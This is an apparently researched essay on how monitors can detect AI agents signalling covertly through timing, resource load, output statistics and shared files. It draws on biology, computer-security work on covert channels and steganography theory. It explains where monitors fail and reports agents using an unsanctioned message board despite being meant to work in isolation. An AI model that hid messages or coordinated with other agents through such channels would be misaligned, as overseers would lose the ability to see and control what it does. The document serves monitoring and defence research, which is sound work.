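# Detecting covert signalling between AI agents through non-linguistic channels

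## What counts as a signal, and what makes a channel covert

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes many steps to complete a task, such as running code, calling tools, and reading and writing files. Developers run many agents at once, often intending each to work alone. Covert signalling is passing information between agents through a path that the rules of the system they run in do not provide for. The information can pass without words, through a delay, a burst of processor use, a skew in a series of choices or a file in a shared directory. Most of the concepts for studying this come from biology and computer security, where researchers were trying to tell communication from coincidence long before AI agents existed.

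### Two agents on one machine

Suppose agents A and B work on unrelated tasks on the same machine, and neither can send the other a message. A monitor (the person or program that watches agents and decides whether they are signalling) reads the trace, which is the record it can see of outputs, tool calls, times and resource use. Again and again over a week, A slows down, and shortly afterwards B drops what it was doing and tries something else.

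If A is signalling, its working speed is the carrier, the ordinary behaviour that hides the signal. But the same log could have other explanations, including chance. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, so a monitor who flags any pattern with a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance should expect to flag about five pairs even if no agent is signalling. There could also be a common cause, such as a scheduled backup that slows A's disk and then breaks B's network connection. Or B may be using a cue: A slows down whenever it starts a large build, B's long jobs tend to time out during those builds, and B has learned to switch to shorter ones. A would run its builds in the same way if B did not exist. The slowing is a signal only if A slows down *because* B responds to it.

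Staring at the log will not separate these, but they predict different results when the monitor interferes.

| Explanation | Monitor collects fresh logs | Monitor slows A at random moments | Monitor keeps B from reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Pattern disappears | B carries on | No effect on A |
| Common cause | Pattern lasts as long as the cause | B carries on | No effect on A |
| Cue | Pattern lasts | B changes course | No effect on A |
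| Signal | Pattern lasts | B changes course | A eventually stops |

Slowing A at random moments is a substitution test, in which the monitor replaces or replays the suspected signal, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the receiver's behaviour changes with it. This rules out chance and the backup as explanations, but it doesn't distinguish a cue from a signal. The monitor needs the last column for that, and the word "eventually" is a weakness there. An agent that chose to signal might give up within minutes of getting no response, while a habit from training could continue indefinitely without a receiver.

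### Signals and cues

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined signals and cues in the way most of their field now does. A signal alters the behaviour of another organism, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A cue is a feature that guides a receiver's behaviour but did not evolve to do so. Scott, Kiers and West (2025), in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, repeat their example of a mosquito that finds a mammal to bite by flying upwind when it detects carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide is a cue because the mammal does not exhale it to attract mosquitoes.

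Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, adds coercion, where the sender's behaviour evolved to affect another animal that has no evolved response to it. A shove is an example. Something similar happens on shared machines when an agent hogs the processor until its neighbour's jobs fail, which changes what the neighbour does without telling it anything.

For AI agents, "evolved" is too narrow, so from here on a signal is a behaviour that changes what a receiver does and that exists, through evolution, training or choice, because it has that effect. Under this definition, a monitor doesn't have to establish what an agent intends or understands, but it does have to know something about the behaviour's history, because a signal and a cue can look identical. De Solan and Aubier (2019), in *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry*, describe spiders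 shaped like ants, which predators tend to avoid. The spider's shape is a signal because predators' avoidance drove its evolution, while the ant's is mostly a cue, produced by environment and developmental constraints. De Solan and Aubier also treat the difference as one of degree and concede that signals and cues are hard to tell apart in the field.

Cues can also turn into signals. In Smit's example, dogs bare their teeth before they bite, so opponents that noticed could get away, and selection on both sides then turned the baring into a threat display. Something similar could plausibly happen to agents that train together or remember past encounters, so a pattern that starts out innocent may later become a signal.

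Scott, Kiers and West compare rival explanations for apparent warnings between plants that share a network. When a caterpillar attacks a tomato plant, other tomato plants connected to it by an underground fungus raise their defences, and popular accounts describe trees as "warning" each other in this way. In the researchers' models, plants rarely evolve to send such a warning, because it helps neighbours that compete for the same light and soil. Two other explanations remain. Attacked plants may leak a cue because suppressing it would harm them more than leaking it does, or the fungus may detect the attack and signal it to the other plants, since it trades nutrients for their carbon and does better with healthy partners. Signalling between agents likewise lasts only where it benefits both sender and receiver, so a monitor should consider what each agent would gain. It should also consider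 whether the infrastructure they share is producing the apparent signalling.

Agents can depend heavily on one another's traces without any clear sign of signalling. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store for saving named values, which the instructions presented as the agent's own workspace. Two agents held complementary halves of one computation, and no agent was told that the others existed. When the store was shared, both agents in the pair reached the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one implementation and 47 of 50 in a second, independent one. With private stores, the figure was 0 of 50 in both, so information did pass between agents through the shared store. But the instructions described the store as a place to keep intermediate work, and an agent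 that saved its half gave that kind of reason. The saved value therefore looks like a cue rather than a signal, though Abrahamsson and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish using another agent's output from intending to communicate.

### The confinement problem

Computer security starts from the path that information takes. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be certain it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. If the program computes wrong answers, the customer has those answers as evidence, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

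Blocking the program's access to files and messages does not solve this. Lampson listed other ways the program could leak information, starting with obvious ones such as writing a file where the owner can collect it. The list also includes the bill for the service, which the owner must see and which could contain information, and ends with the load on the system. Even a program with no permitted outlet affects the machine's performance by running on it, and any other program running at the same time can observe that performance. This channel is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that information theory allows reliable transmission over it as long as the effect is not zero.

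The one simple rule Lampson found sufficient was total isolation, under which the program calls no other program. He called it "quite impractical", because even routine interactions with the operating system, such as taking turns on the processor, can leak information. He proposed instead that the customer specify everything the program feeds into such channels and that the system enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down. Enforcement may be expensive, so a customer willing to tolerate some leakage can instead limit the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry reliably per second or per use. Both approaches require identifying the channels, and Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

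An agent in a sandbox is in much the same position as Lampson's program, except that the program leaks because its owner wrote it to leak, while an agent can find a path by itself. According to METR (2026) and Redwood Research, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they used an unsanctioned message board despite being supposed to work in isolation.

### Covert channels, side channels and tacit coordination

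Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for paths that nobody intended for information transfer at all, and put files and other storage in a separate class. Later usage is broader. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *covert channel* as an unintended or unauthorised path by which two cooperating entities transfer information against the system's security policy without exceeding their access rights. Permission checks are therefore of little help, because each agent acts within its permissions and only their combined actions violate the policy.

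A side channel is an unintended leak through a physical or operational trace, with no sender trying to communicate. In an example from *Time Protection* (2018), a virtual machine on a public cloud leaks information through its normal operation to a malicious neighbour on the same hardware. A covert channel often uses the same hardware but has a deliberate sender, though *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) warns that some of the literature appears to use the two terms interchangeably. If agent B infers agent A's progress from the load on the machine, the load is a cue and B is exploiting a side channel. The load becomes a covert channel if A varies it for B's benefit. Cooperation also increases the leak, and *Time Protection* treats the covert channel as the worst case for bandwidth because both ends are working to get information across.

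Agents can also act in concert without passing anything between them, because they share incentives, inputs or training. This is called tacit coordination. In the classic example, two people each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people do far better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on such games and found that the models often did as well as people or better, but did badly where the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or cultural nuance. Models from the same family agreed more. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) likewise attributes convergence between fully isolated instances of a model to tendencies they probably share from training.

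A monitor therefore has to measure how often agents agree without any contact. Aharon and colleagues use the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players made the same choice. If $n$ players choose and $m_j$ of them pick option $j$,

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose ten copies of a model each choose a number from 1 to 100, and seven choose 50 while three choose 1. The index, which is the share of pairs that match, is $(42+6)/90$, or about 0.53. A monitor who assumed that every number was equally likely would have expected 0.01 and might take the agreement as proof that the agents had communicated. To check, the monitor can cut every path between the agents and run them again. The agreement will disappear if it depended on a covert channel, but not if it came from tacit coordination.

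Tacit coordination and communication can also work together. In *More than Independent* (2026), some copies of a model hold an answer that other copies are looking for. A rule forbids them from passing it on, but all the copies can reach a shared wiki. While the wiki is empty, a holder and a seeker meet only if both happen to pick the same page title. Their choice of title is tacit coordination, and the note that the holder leaves on the page is communication.

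### Four families of carrier

The non-linguistic carriers available to agents fall into four rough families, and each requires different records.

A timing channel carries information in when something happens. A monitor would have to record the start and end of every action on a common clock, at least as precisely as the receiving agent can perceive those times.

Resource use covers processor load, memory, disk, network traffic and shared quotas. It overlaps with timing because, in what NIST calls a *covert timing channel*, one entity varies its own use of a resource to change the response time that another entity observes. The monitor therefore needs a record of each agent's consumption over time, not just the total, and of what each of the other agents could have observed of it.

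An agent can signal through output statistics, which are patterns across many outputs, such as how often it chooses one of several equivalent options. Each output looks normal by itself, so this is a form of steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message in an innocent-looking carrier. To detect it, a monitor would have to keep complete outputs, and enough of them to establish what the agent produces when it is not signalling.

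Agents can also signal through changes to the environment, such as a file, a cache entry or a wiki page. NIST's *covert storage channel* fits this family, since one entity writes to a storage location that another later reads. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared medium stigmergy. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) recounts their distinction between work that is itself the stimulus, like a half-built column in a termite nest that prompts termites to finish it, and a separate mark, such as a pheromone trail. This is close to the distinction between cue and signal. The monitor would have to log every write and read, with the agent and the time. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, the agents could not see who had written an entry, so the experimenters needed their own log to tell whose value an agent had read.

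Reading the agents' messages detects very little of this signalling. Timing, resource use and most environment changes leave no message. Signalling through output statistics may leave one, but the message can be true, relevant and harmless while the choice among equivalent wordings carries the information. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that screening messages one at a time does not reveal the meaning a receiver has learned to give them through earlier exchanges.

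### What an observer has to show

To establish that agent A's slowing is a signal to agent B, an observer has to show that the slowing varies with something A knows, that B acts on it, and that the slowing occurs because B acts on it.

The variation can be measured. Suppose A's tests pass half the time, and A slows down after every failure and never after a pass. A's pace then carries one bit of mutual information about the result, which is enough to settle a fifty-fifty question. If A slows down equally often either way, its pace carries no information about the tests, though it might still carry information about something the observer has not thought of. It helps a great deal if the observer controls what A knows and can assign it at random.

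Showing that B acts on the slowing requires separate evidence. Abrahamsson and colleagues adopt a distinction by Ryan Lowe and colleagues between positive signalling, where a message carries information about its sender, and positive listening, where it changes what the receiver does. An access log or a correlation can be misleading evidence of positive listening. In one of the runs, the log shows an agent reading a neighbour's value of 77, but the agent judged it incorrect and submitted its own answer of 52, so the read changed nothing. A substitution test, in which the observer changes the suspected signal and watches whether the receiver's behaviour changes, gives much better evidence.

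The hardest part to prove is that the slowing occurs *because* of its effect on B, and everything shown up to that point is compatible with a cue. It would help to show that the slowing stops when B is absent or when B's response no longer benefits A, or that the behaviour develops only in agents trained with a receiver that responded. An investigator with only the trace of a single incident will probably have none of this evidence. Proof that B can learn A's secrets from the slowing is still reason enough to close the path, but it doesn't establish that A was signalling.

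## Theory: what a monitor can detect in principle

### The prisoners and the warden

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons imagined two accomplices about to be locked in widely separated cells. They can communicate only through the warden's couriers, and the warden insists on reading every message. He allows the exchange because he hopes to trick one of them with a forged message. The prisoners accept his terms because they need to plan an escape, so they have to do it in messages that look harmless to him.

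*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the prisoners' problem to proposals for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, under which the host of a communication channel could decrypt each message and confirm that it contained only what the parties had agreed. A message could pass that check and still give its receiver extra information. Simmons showed that, under "quite reasonable conditions", detecting this could be as hard as breaking the cipher. Here the prisoners correspond to two agents, their letters to a series of response times, and the warden to a monitor that sees agent A slow down.

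### Detection as a choice between two distributions

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's job into a standard problem in statistics. An innocent sender's behaviour follows one probability distribution and a signalling sender's follows another, and the monitor has to decide which of them produced what it sees. It can go wrong by flagging an innocent sender or by missing a signal. How well it can do depends on how far apart the two distributions are, and the relative entropy $D$ measures that:

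$$D(P_1\,\|\,P_0)=\sum_x P_1(x)\,\ln\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

Here $x$ is anything the monitor might observe, such as a fast answer or a slow one. $P_0(x)$ is the probability of $x$ if the agent is innocent, $P_1(x)$ is its probability if the agent is signalling, and the sum is over every possible $x$. The logarithm is the weight of evidence for signalling that one observation of $x$ provides, so $D$ is the average weight per observation when the agent is signalling. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. $D$ is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

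The relative entropy $D$ limits every test, because a detector's verdict is a function of the log, and applying a function to the observations never increases $D$. A more capable model reading the same log can get closer to this limit but can't pass it. Averaging is also a function of the data, so a log that holds hourly averages instead of individual response times may have lost the difference before any test begins.

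If the monitor makes $n$ independent observations and the share of signals it is allowed to miss is fixed, then by a form of Stein's lemma its lowest achievable false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags, falls roughly as $e^{-nD}$. Cachin states the lemma with the false-positive rate fixed and the share of missed signals falling, which swaps $P_0$ and $P_1$ in the formula and makes little difference when the two are close.

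Take an agent that answers fast half the time when innocent and 60% of the time when signalling. Then

$$D = 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.020\ \text{nats}.$$

The monitor needs about 340 answers to bring the false-positive rate near 1 in 1,000, because $nD$ has to reach $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. It could then flag any agent with at least 199 fast answers out of 340. It would still miss about 27% of signalling agents, because the miss rate in Stein's lemma is held fixed but need not be small. Cutting the miss rate to 1% while keeping the same false-positive rate takes about 720 answers.

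If signalling shifts the share of fast answers to only 51%, $D$ falls to about 0.0002 and the monitor needs about 34,500 answers. For small shifts, $D$ is proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as much data to detect. A monitor that checks thousands of pairs of agents also needs a stricter standard of proof, but tightening it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 takes only two-thirds more data per pair.

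These figures assume independent observations, but response times are rarely independent, since a busy machine tends to stay busy for a while. If the answers come in runs of ten at the same speed, the 340 answers amount to only 34 independent observations, and the rule of 199 would flag an innocent agent about one time in five.

The figures also assume that the monitor knows exactly how an innocent agent behaves. Suppose the machine is slightly less busy than when the monitor measured its baseline, so an innocent agent now answers fast 51% of the time rather than 50%. A monitor with 34,500 answers and a cut-off set for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag this agent nearly three-quarters of the time, and more data would make a false alarm more likely. A monitor therefore can't use a baseline that may be off by one percentage point to detect a shift of that size, however many answers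 it collects.

Cachin considered it crucial that the model describe real data accurately. In his example, a message in unbreakable encryption counts as perfectly hidden if innocent messages are random bits, although no real warden would let such a message through. For language models, a baseline for innocent text may be impossible to establish. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that building one from innocent examples is circular, because nobody can yet tell which examples are innocent. Normal reasoning also varies considerably between models. A baseline for timing should be easier to get, since an operator can run an agent alone, though an agent trained to signal habitually might still do so.

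### Mutual information and the shuffling test

A monitor can avoid modelling each agent separately by asking whether A's behaviour and B's are related at all. Mutual information measures this in bits:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

$X$ might be A's pace and $Y$ what B does next. $p(x,y)$ is the probability of seeing $x$ and $y$ together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are their separate probabilities. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)p(y)$, so every logarithm is zero and so is $I$. The formula is the relative entropy between the actual joint distribution, $p(x,y)$, and the one we would see if the two records were unrelated, $p(x)p(y)$.

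The same formula measures how much A's pace reveals about what A knows. Suppose A's tests pass half the time, and A answers fast 60% of the time after a pass and 40% after a failure. Its pace then carries roughly 0.029 bits of information about the latest result.

Estimates of $I$ from short records tend to come out too high. Chance makes some combinations of $x$ and $y$ more common than others, and the formula counts that unevenness as information. When the true value is zero, errors can't cancel out, because $I$ is never negative. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, give an approximation for this bias that holds when every possible combination has occurred many times. If $X$ has $r$ possible values, $Y$ has $s$ and all combinations can occur, the bias after $N$ observations is about

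$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Two unrelated agents with ten activity levels each will therefore appear to share about 0.058 bits after 1,000 observations, twice the 0.029 bits actually shared in the example above.

The bias grows with the number of levels, which makes timing data especially easy to misread. Ince and colleagues warn neuroscientists that the exact timing of nerve impulses can seem more informative than their count just because there are more possible timings. Recording an agent's delays to the millisecond has the same effect. Grouping the delays into a few levels reduces the bias but may throw away the signal. A better formula can't remove the bias entirely either, because no estimator for continuous quantities is unbiased for every distribution, according to *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019).

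The monitor can instead measure how large $I$ gets by chance. It computes $I$ for A and B, then computes it again for A paired with each of many agents that did B's job in other runs and never met A. These pairs have as many observations and levels as the real pair, so they have about the same bias. If A and B have no link, the probability that they score higher than all of 999 such pairs is 1 in 1,000. When the only question is whether a link exists, Ince and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimate, because corrections add noise that makes a real link harder to detect.

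Re-pairing also accounts for similarities that arise because two agents are doing the same job. Studies of whether people's heartbeats synchronise face the same problem, since two people doing the same task may show similar changes without affecting each other. *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty* uses 13,260 pairs of heartbeat recordings from people who had never interacted, matched by task and session. Re-pairing can't account for a cause that only the real pair shares. If a backup slows A and then disrupts B, but the stand-ins for B ran on another machine, the real pair will stand out even though neither agent is signalling.

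Keeping the real pair and scrambling the order of one agent's actions is simpler, but it fails badly for agents that change over time. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this method on learning agents from separate training runs, which could not have influenced one another. They used transfer entropy, a relative of mutual information that measures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action beyond what the other's own past predicts. All the agents explored less as training went on, so their behaviour drifted. Scrambling removed this drift from the comparison data only, so the test reported influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another, when it should have done so in about 5%.

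Scrambling only within blocks of training time preserves the drift, and it lowered the false-positive rates to 5.25% and 5.50%. In the same drifting records, it detected 82.5% of the artificial links that Papadopoulos and Psannis had inserted at one strength in the first game. But the false-positive rate rose to 9.80% when that game had four learning agents instead of one. The method can also miss an influence that builds up slowly, because the scrambled data contain the same build-up.

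A shuffling test is also invalid if the true labels were used to select its data. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, made and then corrected this mistake when analysing logs from a wiki that AI agents had used as an improvised message board. The test counted pairs of edits made to the same page at about the same time by different agents, and compared that count with the counts after shuffling the agents' names. The first result seemed to show coordination (p ≈ 0.0005). But the code had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs counted, and no shuffle could produce a higher count. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the count equalled the total number of pairs.

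The corrected test found instead that edits close together tended to come from the same agent. Yet by Murtuza's count, 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of those analysed, contained communication between agents in plain words. The timing of the edits did not reveal coordination that anyone could have read on the page, so a negative result from one statistic is weak evidence that agents are working separately.

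Even a link that survives a fair comparison may not come from messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses, and their only connection was feedback on whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl sorted the guesses into two levels to limit the bias, and still found that the guesses of a pair of agents together held information about the pair's next guesses that neither agent's guesses held alone.

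### What watching alone cannot establish

If the two distributions are identical, $D$ is zero and no test on the carrier does better than guessing, however many observations there are. A sender can hide messages this perfectly when it knows the carrier's distribution exactly. For example, if the agent that slows down after every failed test fails half its tests at random, it is slow half the time, just like an agent that slows down at random. A monitor that sees only the agent's pace can't tell the two apart, although the first agent's pace reveals every test result.

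*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit holds even for a monitor with more information than any real one could have: the exact distribution of the messages, the distribution of the sender's private information, and how an authorised sender would behave. The monitor lacks only a trusted record of which private facts lay behind which message. Without that record, the leak could be anything from zero to a maximum that depends on the two distributions. Watching a receiver whose behaviour is already understood adds no information, because its actions depend only on messages the monitor has already seen.

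Checking that each message suits its task can also miss a leak, because a sender can leak a full bit of private information while the joint distribution of tasks, messages and actions stays exactly the same. Pandey and colleagues found that the monitor can work out the total leak only if every task fixes either the authorised message or all the remaining private information. Real monitors have less information. The one in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) has access only to messages, tool calls and timing, and often not all of those.

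*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) claims more broadly that agents can coordinate in ways indistinguishable from benign interaction "even under full observability of communication". Pandey and colleagues' proof supports this for a single exchange in which the sender can choose any relation between its private information and its messages.

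A trusted record of what the sender knew makes covert signalling much easier to detect. In one of Pandey and colleagues' examples, a monitor that knows the private fact behind a single message can tell an innocent sender from a leaking one 75% of the time, against 50% without it. They were considering a personal assistant that handles medical records, where telling the monitor the private fact would itself be a disclosure. A company running its own agents often doesn't have this problem, because it can log everything an agent read before it acted. But if the sender and receiver share a secret key, the monitor may detect nothing even with a complete record of what the sender knew.

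Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much a message helps its receiver. An auditor gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a trusted stand-in of similar ability that doesn't know any secret code, then scores both on a task. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain from the message minus the stand-in's. If the message raises the receiver's success rate by 30 percentage points and the stand-in's by 5, the gap is 25 points.

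This is consistent with the proof that watching the receiver adds nothing, because Anwar and colleagues' auditor also sets the task, knows the right answers and runs a comparison. The method doesn't need a baseline of innocent messages, but it does need a stand-in that matches the receiver in everything except having the code, since a difference in skill could also produce a gap. The auditor also has to choose a task for which the hidden information is useful.

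*Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, observes that nobody knows the distribution of digital media such as photographs perfectly, so every practical method leaves $D$ above zero. Because evidence builds up with each image, the amount a sender can hide without near-certain detection grows only with the square root of the number of images. Under this "square root law", a hundred times as many images can carry only ten times as much hidden data. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because in some other models of steganography the hidden message can grow in proportion to the traffic.

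As with photographs, a sender probably can't reproduce innocent patterns of timing or resource use exactly. An agent would have to know how its delays vary with the load on the machine, the time of day and the activity of every other agent, and it can observe little of that. Perfect hiding is more plausible in a language model's text, because the model computes an explicit probability for each next word. But the monitor doesn't know the exact distribution of innocent delays either, so detection depends on its estimate being more accurate than the sender's. And if the sender has only one short message to convey, the monitor may never get enough observations to detect it.

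### Monitors that alter the carrier

A passive monitor, like Cachin's warden, only watches, while an active one changes what passes through. During the Second World War, American postal censors deleted the X's from lovers' letters, shifted the hands of watches and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied asking whether father was dead or deceased. Since the two words mean the same thing, the reply suggested that the exact word had mattered. The censor had in effect run a substitution test, which provides evidence about cause that a passive monitor can't get from any number of unaltered telegrams.

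An active monitor can also shrink a channel without first proving that anyone is using it. Take the agent that answers fast 60% of the time after a pass and 40% after a failure. Suppose the monitor holds its answers and, for a random half of them, decides by coin toss whether to release them fast or slow. The receiver now sees fast answers 55% of the time after a pass and 45% after a failure. This halves the shift and cuts the information in each answer to a quarter, from about 0.029 bits to 0.007. Anyone testing the altered times also needs about four times as many observations, so the monitor should record the agent's pace before changing it.

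Leaving the sender fewer choices can be more effective than adding noise. If there are only $K$ permitted messages, each can carry at most $\log_2 K$ bits. Pandey and colleagues tried this with a small language model that read incident records and wrote short messages, from which a receiver picked one of 16 routes. They replaced each message with a standard message naming the same route. The receiver's decisions stayed the same, and the message could now reveal at most 0.028 bits about a private yes-or-no fact, whereas free text could reveal the whole bit. For a fact equally likely to be true or false whatever the route, the limit in bits is twice the share of messages that name the wrong route. This limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a key.

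That guarantee covers what the message contains but not when it arrives. Extending it to timing would require releasing every answer on a fixed schedule, which makes all the agents wait as long as the slowest answer the schedule allows. Enforcing this for every shared resource would be close to the total isolation that Lampson called impractical. Security standards have set thresholds for a covert channel's bandwidth instead of requiring it to be zero.

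Intervention also makes detection harder in some ways. Agents may work differently when their answers arrive late or their resources change, so the monitor has to remeasure its baseline of innocent behaviour. An agent that notices the interference may also stop signalling before the monitor has collected enough evidence. An active monitor also disrupts some useful, innocent patterns. If B had merely learned to avoid starting long jobs while A was running a build, disguising A's slowdowns would make B's jobs time out again.

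## Animal studies: how biologists show that a behaviour is a signal

The wartime censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" learned something from the recipient's reaction. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, provoke such reactions on purpose. In 1890 Richard Garner recorded the calls of capuchin and rhesus monkeys on an early phonograph and played them back to other monkeys in the zoos of Washington and New York, according to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to the method. Other researchers forgot his work, but playback later became the usual way to test whether a call affects the animals that hear it.

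Ethologists first describe a behaviour closely enough that another observer could recognise it, then record when it occurs and what other animals do next. A correlation between the behaviour and the response could have several causes, so they next use playback, reproducing the behaviour with a recording or a model while the sender is absent, and check whether the response still follows. They then still have to find out whether the sender behaves this way because of the response.

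Playback can't settle whether a behaviour is a signal, because animals also react to cues. Testing whether the sender's behaviour depends on an audience gives better evidence. In 1986 Marcel Gyger, Stephen Karakashian and Peter Marler found that cockerels gave more alarm calls on seeing a hawk model overhead when a companion was nearby than when they were alone. A pure fright reflex should not depend on company, although company might also make a bird more alert. Researchers also look for a benefit to the sender, and for features of the behaviour that make little sense without a receiver.

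### The honeybee dance dispute

If someone puts a saucer of honey outdoors, hours or days may pass before a bee finds it, but large numbers arrive soon after the first visit. According to *Dance Language* (Visscher, 2003), people have inferred since at least Aristotle that the first bees recruit their nestmates. The Austrian biologist Karl von Frisch thought the bees did this by dancing. A forager back from distant food runs in a straight line on the vertical comb while waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle between this run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, so a run straight up the comb corresponds to food in the sun's direction. The waggling lasts longer the farther away the food is. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, a review, describes this relationship as roughly linear from under 100 metres to over a kilometre,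 with a slope that differs between landscapes.

In *Honeybees*, von Frisch (1967) argued that foragers use their dances to "inform their hive mates of the location of the feeding place". He trained a few bees to visit a feeder, set out scented plates at other distances and in other directions, and counted the newcomers at each. Most turned up near the place that matched the dance.

Adrian Wenner and Patrick Wells thought that smell could explain this. A forager brings home the scent of the food and its surroundings, which nestmates could learn and search for. In 1969 they and Dennis Johnson compared the predictions of the two hypotheses and concluded that the scent hypothesis was better at predicting where recruits went. Few recruits arrived when the food had no scent. Wenner and his colleagues also questioned the layout of von Frisch's plates, because bees searching for a scent tend to gather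 near the middle of a group of scented plates, wherever the dance points.

Both sides agreed that the dance contained the location, since a person with a protractor and a stopwatch could read it, but Wenner and Wells doubted that bees read it. Gadagkar records in *The Honeybee Dance-Language Controversy* that von Frisch received a Nobel Prize in 1973, mainly for deciphering the dance. At the time, Wells and Wenner were still arguing that his hypothesis failed to predict the bees' behaviour.

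James Gould designed an experiment in which the two hypotheses predicted that bees would search in different places. Bees dance relative to gravity in the dark, but if they can see a bright lamp, they treat it as the sun. Gould painted over the dancers' ocelli, three small eyes that affect a bee's sensitivity to light, and left the other bees unpainted. At the right brightness, the dancers ignored the lamp while the bees following them treated it as the sun. If the food is 40° to the right of the sun, the dancer runs 40° to the right of straight up. With the lamp 30° to the right of straight up, the followers see a run only 10° to the right of their "sun", so if they use the dance, they should fly 30° to the left of the feeder. Bees tracking a scent should go to the feeder itself.

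Gould reported in 1975 that recruits went mainly where the misread dance pointed, and that their destination shifted when he moved the lamp. The feeder and its scent had not moved, so scent could not explain the shift. But his dancers were live bees, and he had not shown which part of their performance the followers used.

Axel Michelsen and colleagues then built a brass model of a dancing bee, coated it with beeswax and gave it a vibrating wing. A computer moved it through the dance, and it dispensed drops of scented sugar water. The model had never been to a feeder, so it could not carry the scent of a particular place. Recruits nevertheless searched mostly in the direction and at the distance that its dance indicated. By changing one part of the dance at a time, Michelsen and colleagues found that the waggling run, not the return loop, carried this information. The model recruited fewer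 bees than live dancers do, so it probably lacked something they provide.

All of these researchers inferred the routes from where the bees arrived. Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, instead attached transponders to recruits and followed them with radar. The bees flew towards the feeder and then began to search. The researchers carried some recruits to another place before releasing them. These bees flew the direction and distance that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder, and ended up where there was no food, so they could not have been following another bee or the smell of the feeder.

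The radar data also gave Wenner and Wells some support. *Bees as Biosensors*, a review that considers scent undervalued, notes that only 2 of 19 tracked bees found the feeder, while the others searched for up to 20 minutes and as far as 200 metres from it. According to *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, recruits probably use scents, other bees and their knowledge of the area as well as the dance. The dance seems to bring a bee near the food, where scent becomes important.

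To show that bees dance *because* of this effect, biologists need evidence that it benefits the colony. In 2002 Gavin Sherman and Kirk Visscher compared colonies whose dances showed direction with colonies in which they had disrupted the direction information. The disrupted colonies recruited fewer bees to syrup feeders. When the colonies foraged on natural flowers, the direction information increased the food they collected at some times and made no difference at others. A monitor looking for a benefit from signalling between agents could therefore miss it if it tested only easy tasks.

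### Vervet monkeys and their alarm calls

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Thomas Struhsaker described the calls in the 1960s, and *Aping Language*, a history of the field, recounts how Peter Marler sent Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney to Kenya to study them further.

A monkey that runs up a tree after a leopard alarm may have seen the leopard itself, so Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler played recorded alarms with no predator around. According to their 1980 report, quoted in *The Indexical Voice*, the monkeys ran into trees for leopard alarms, looked up for eagle alarms and looked down for snake alarms. These different responses also counted against the idea that every alarm simply frightens the listeners, who then look around and decide what to do, because the three recordings should then have produced much the same response. Biologists now describe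 such calls as functionally referential. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls, elicit affect-based and object-based mental representations in a bonobo* defines this as meaning that animals reliably produce the call for one kind of thing and receivers react as they would to the thing itself.

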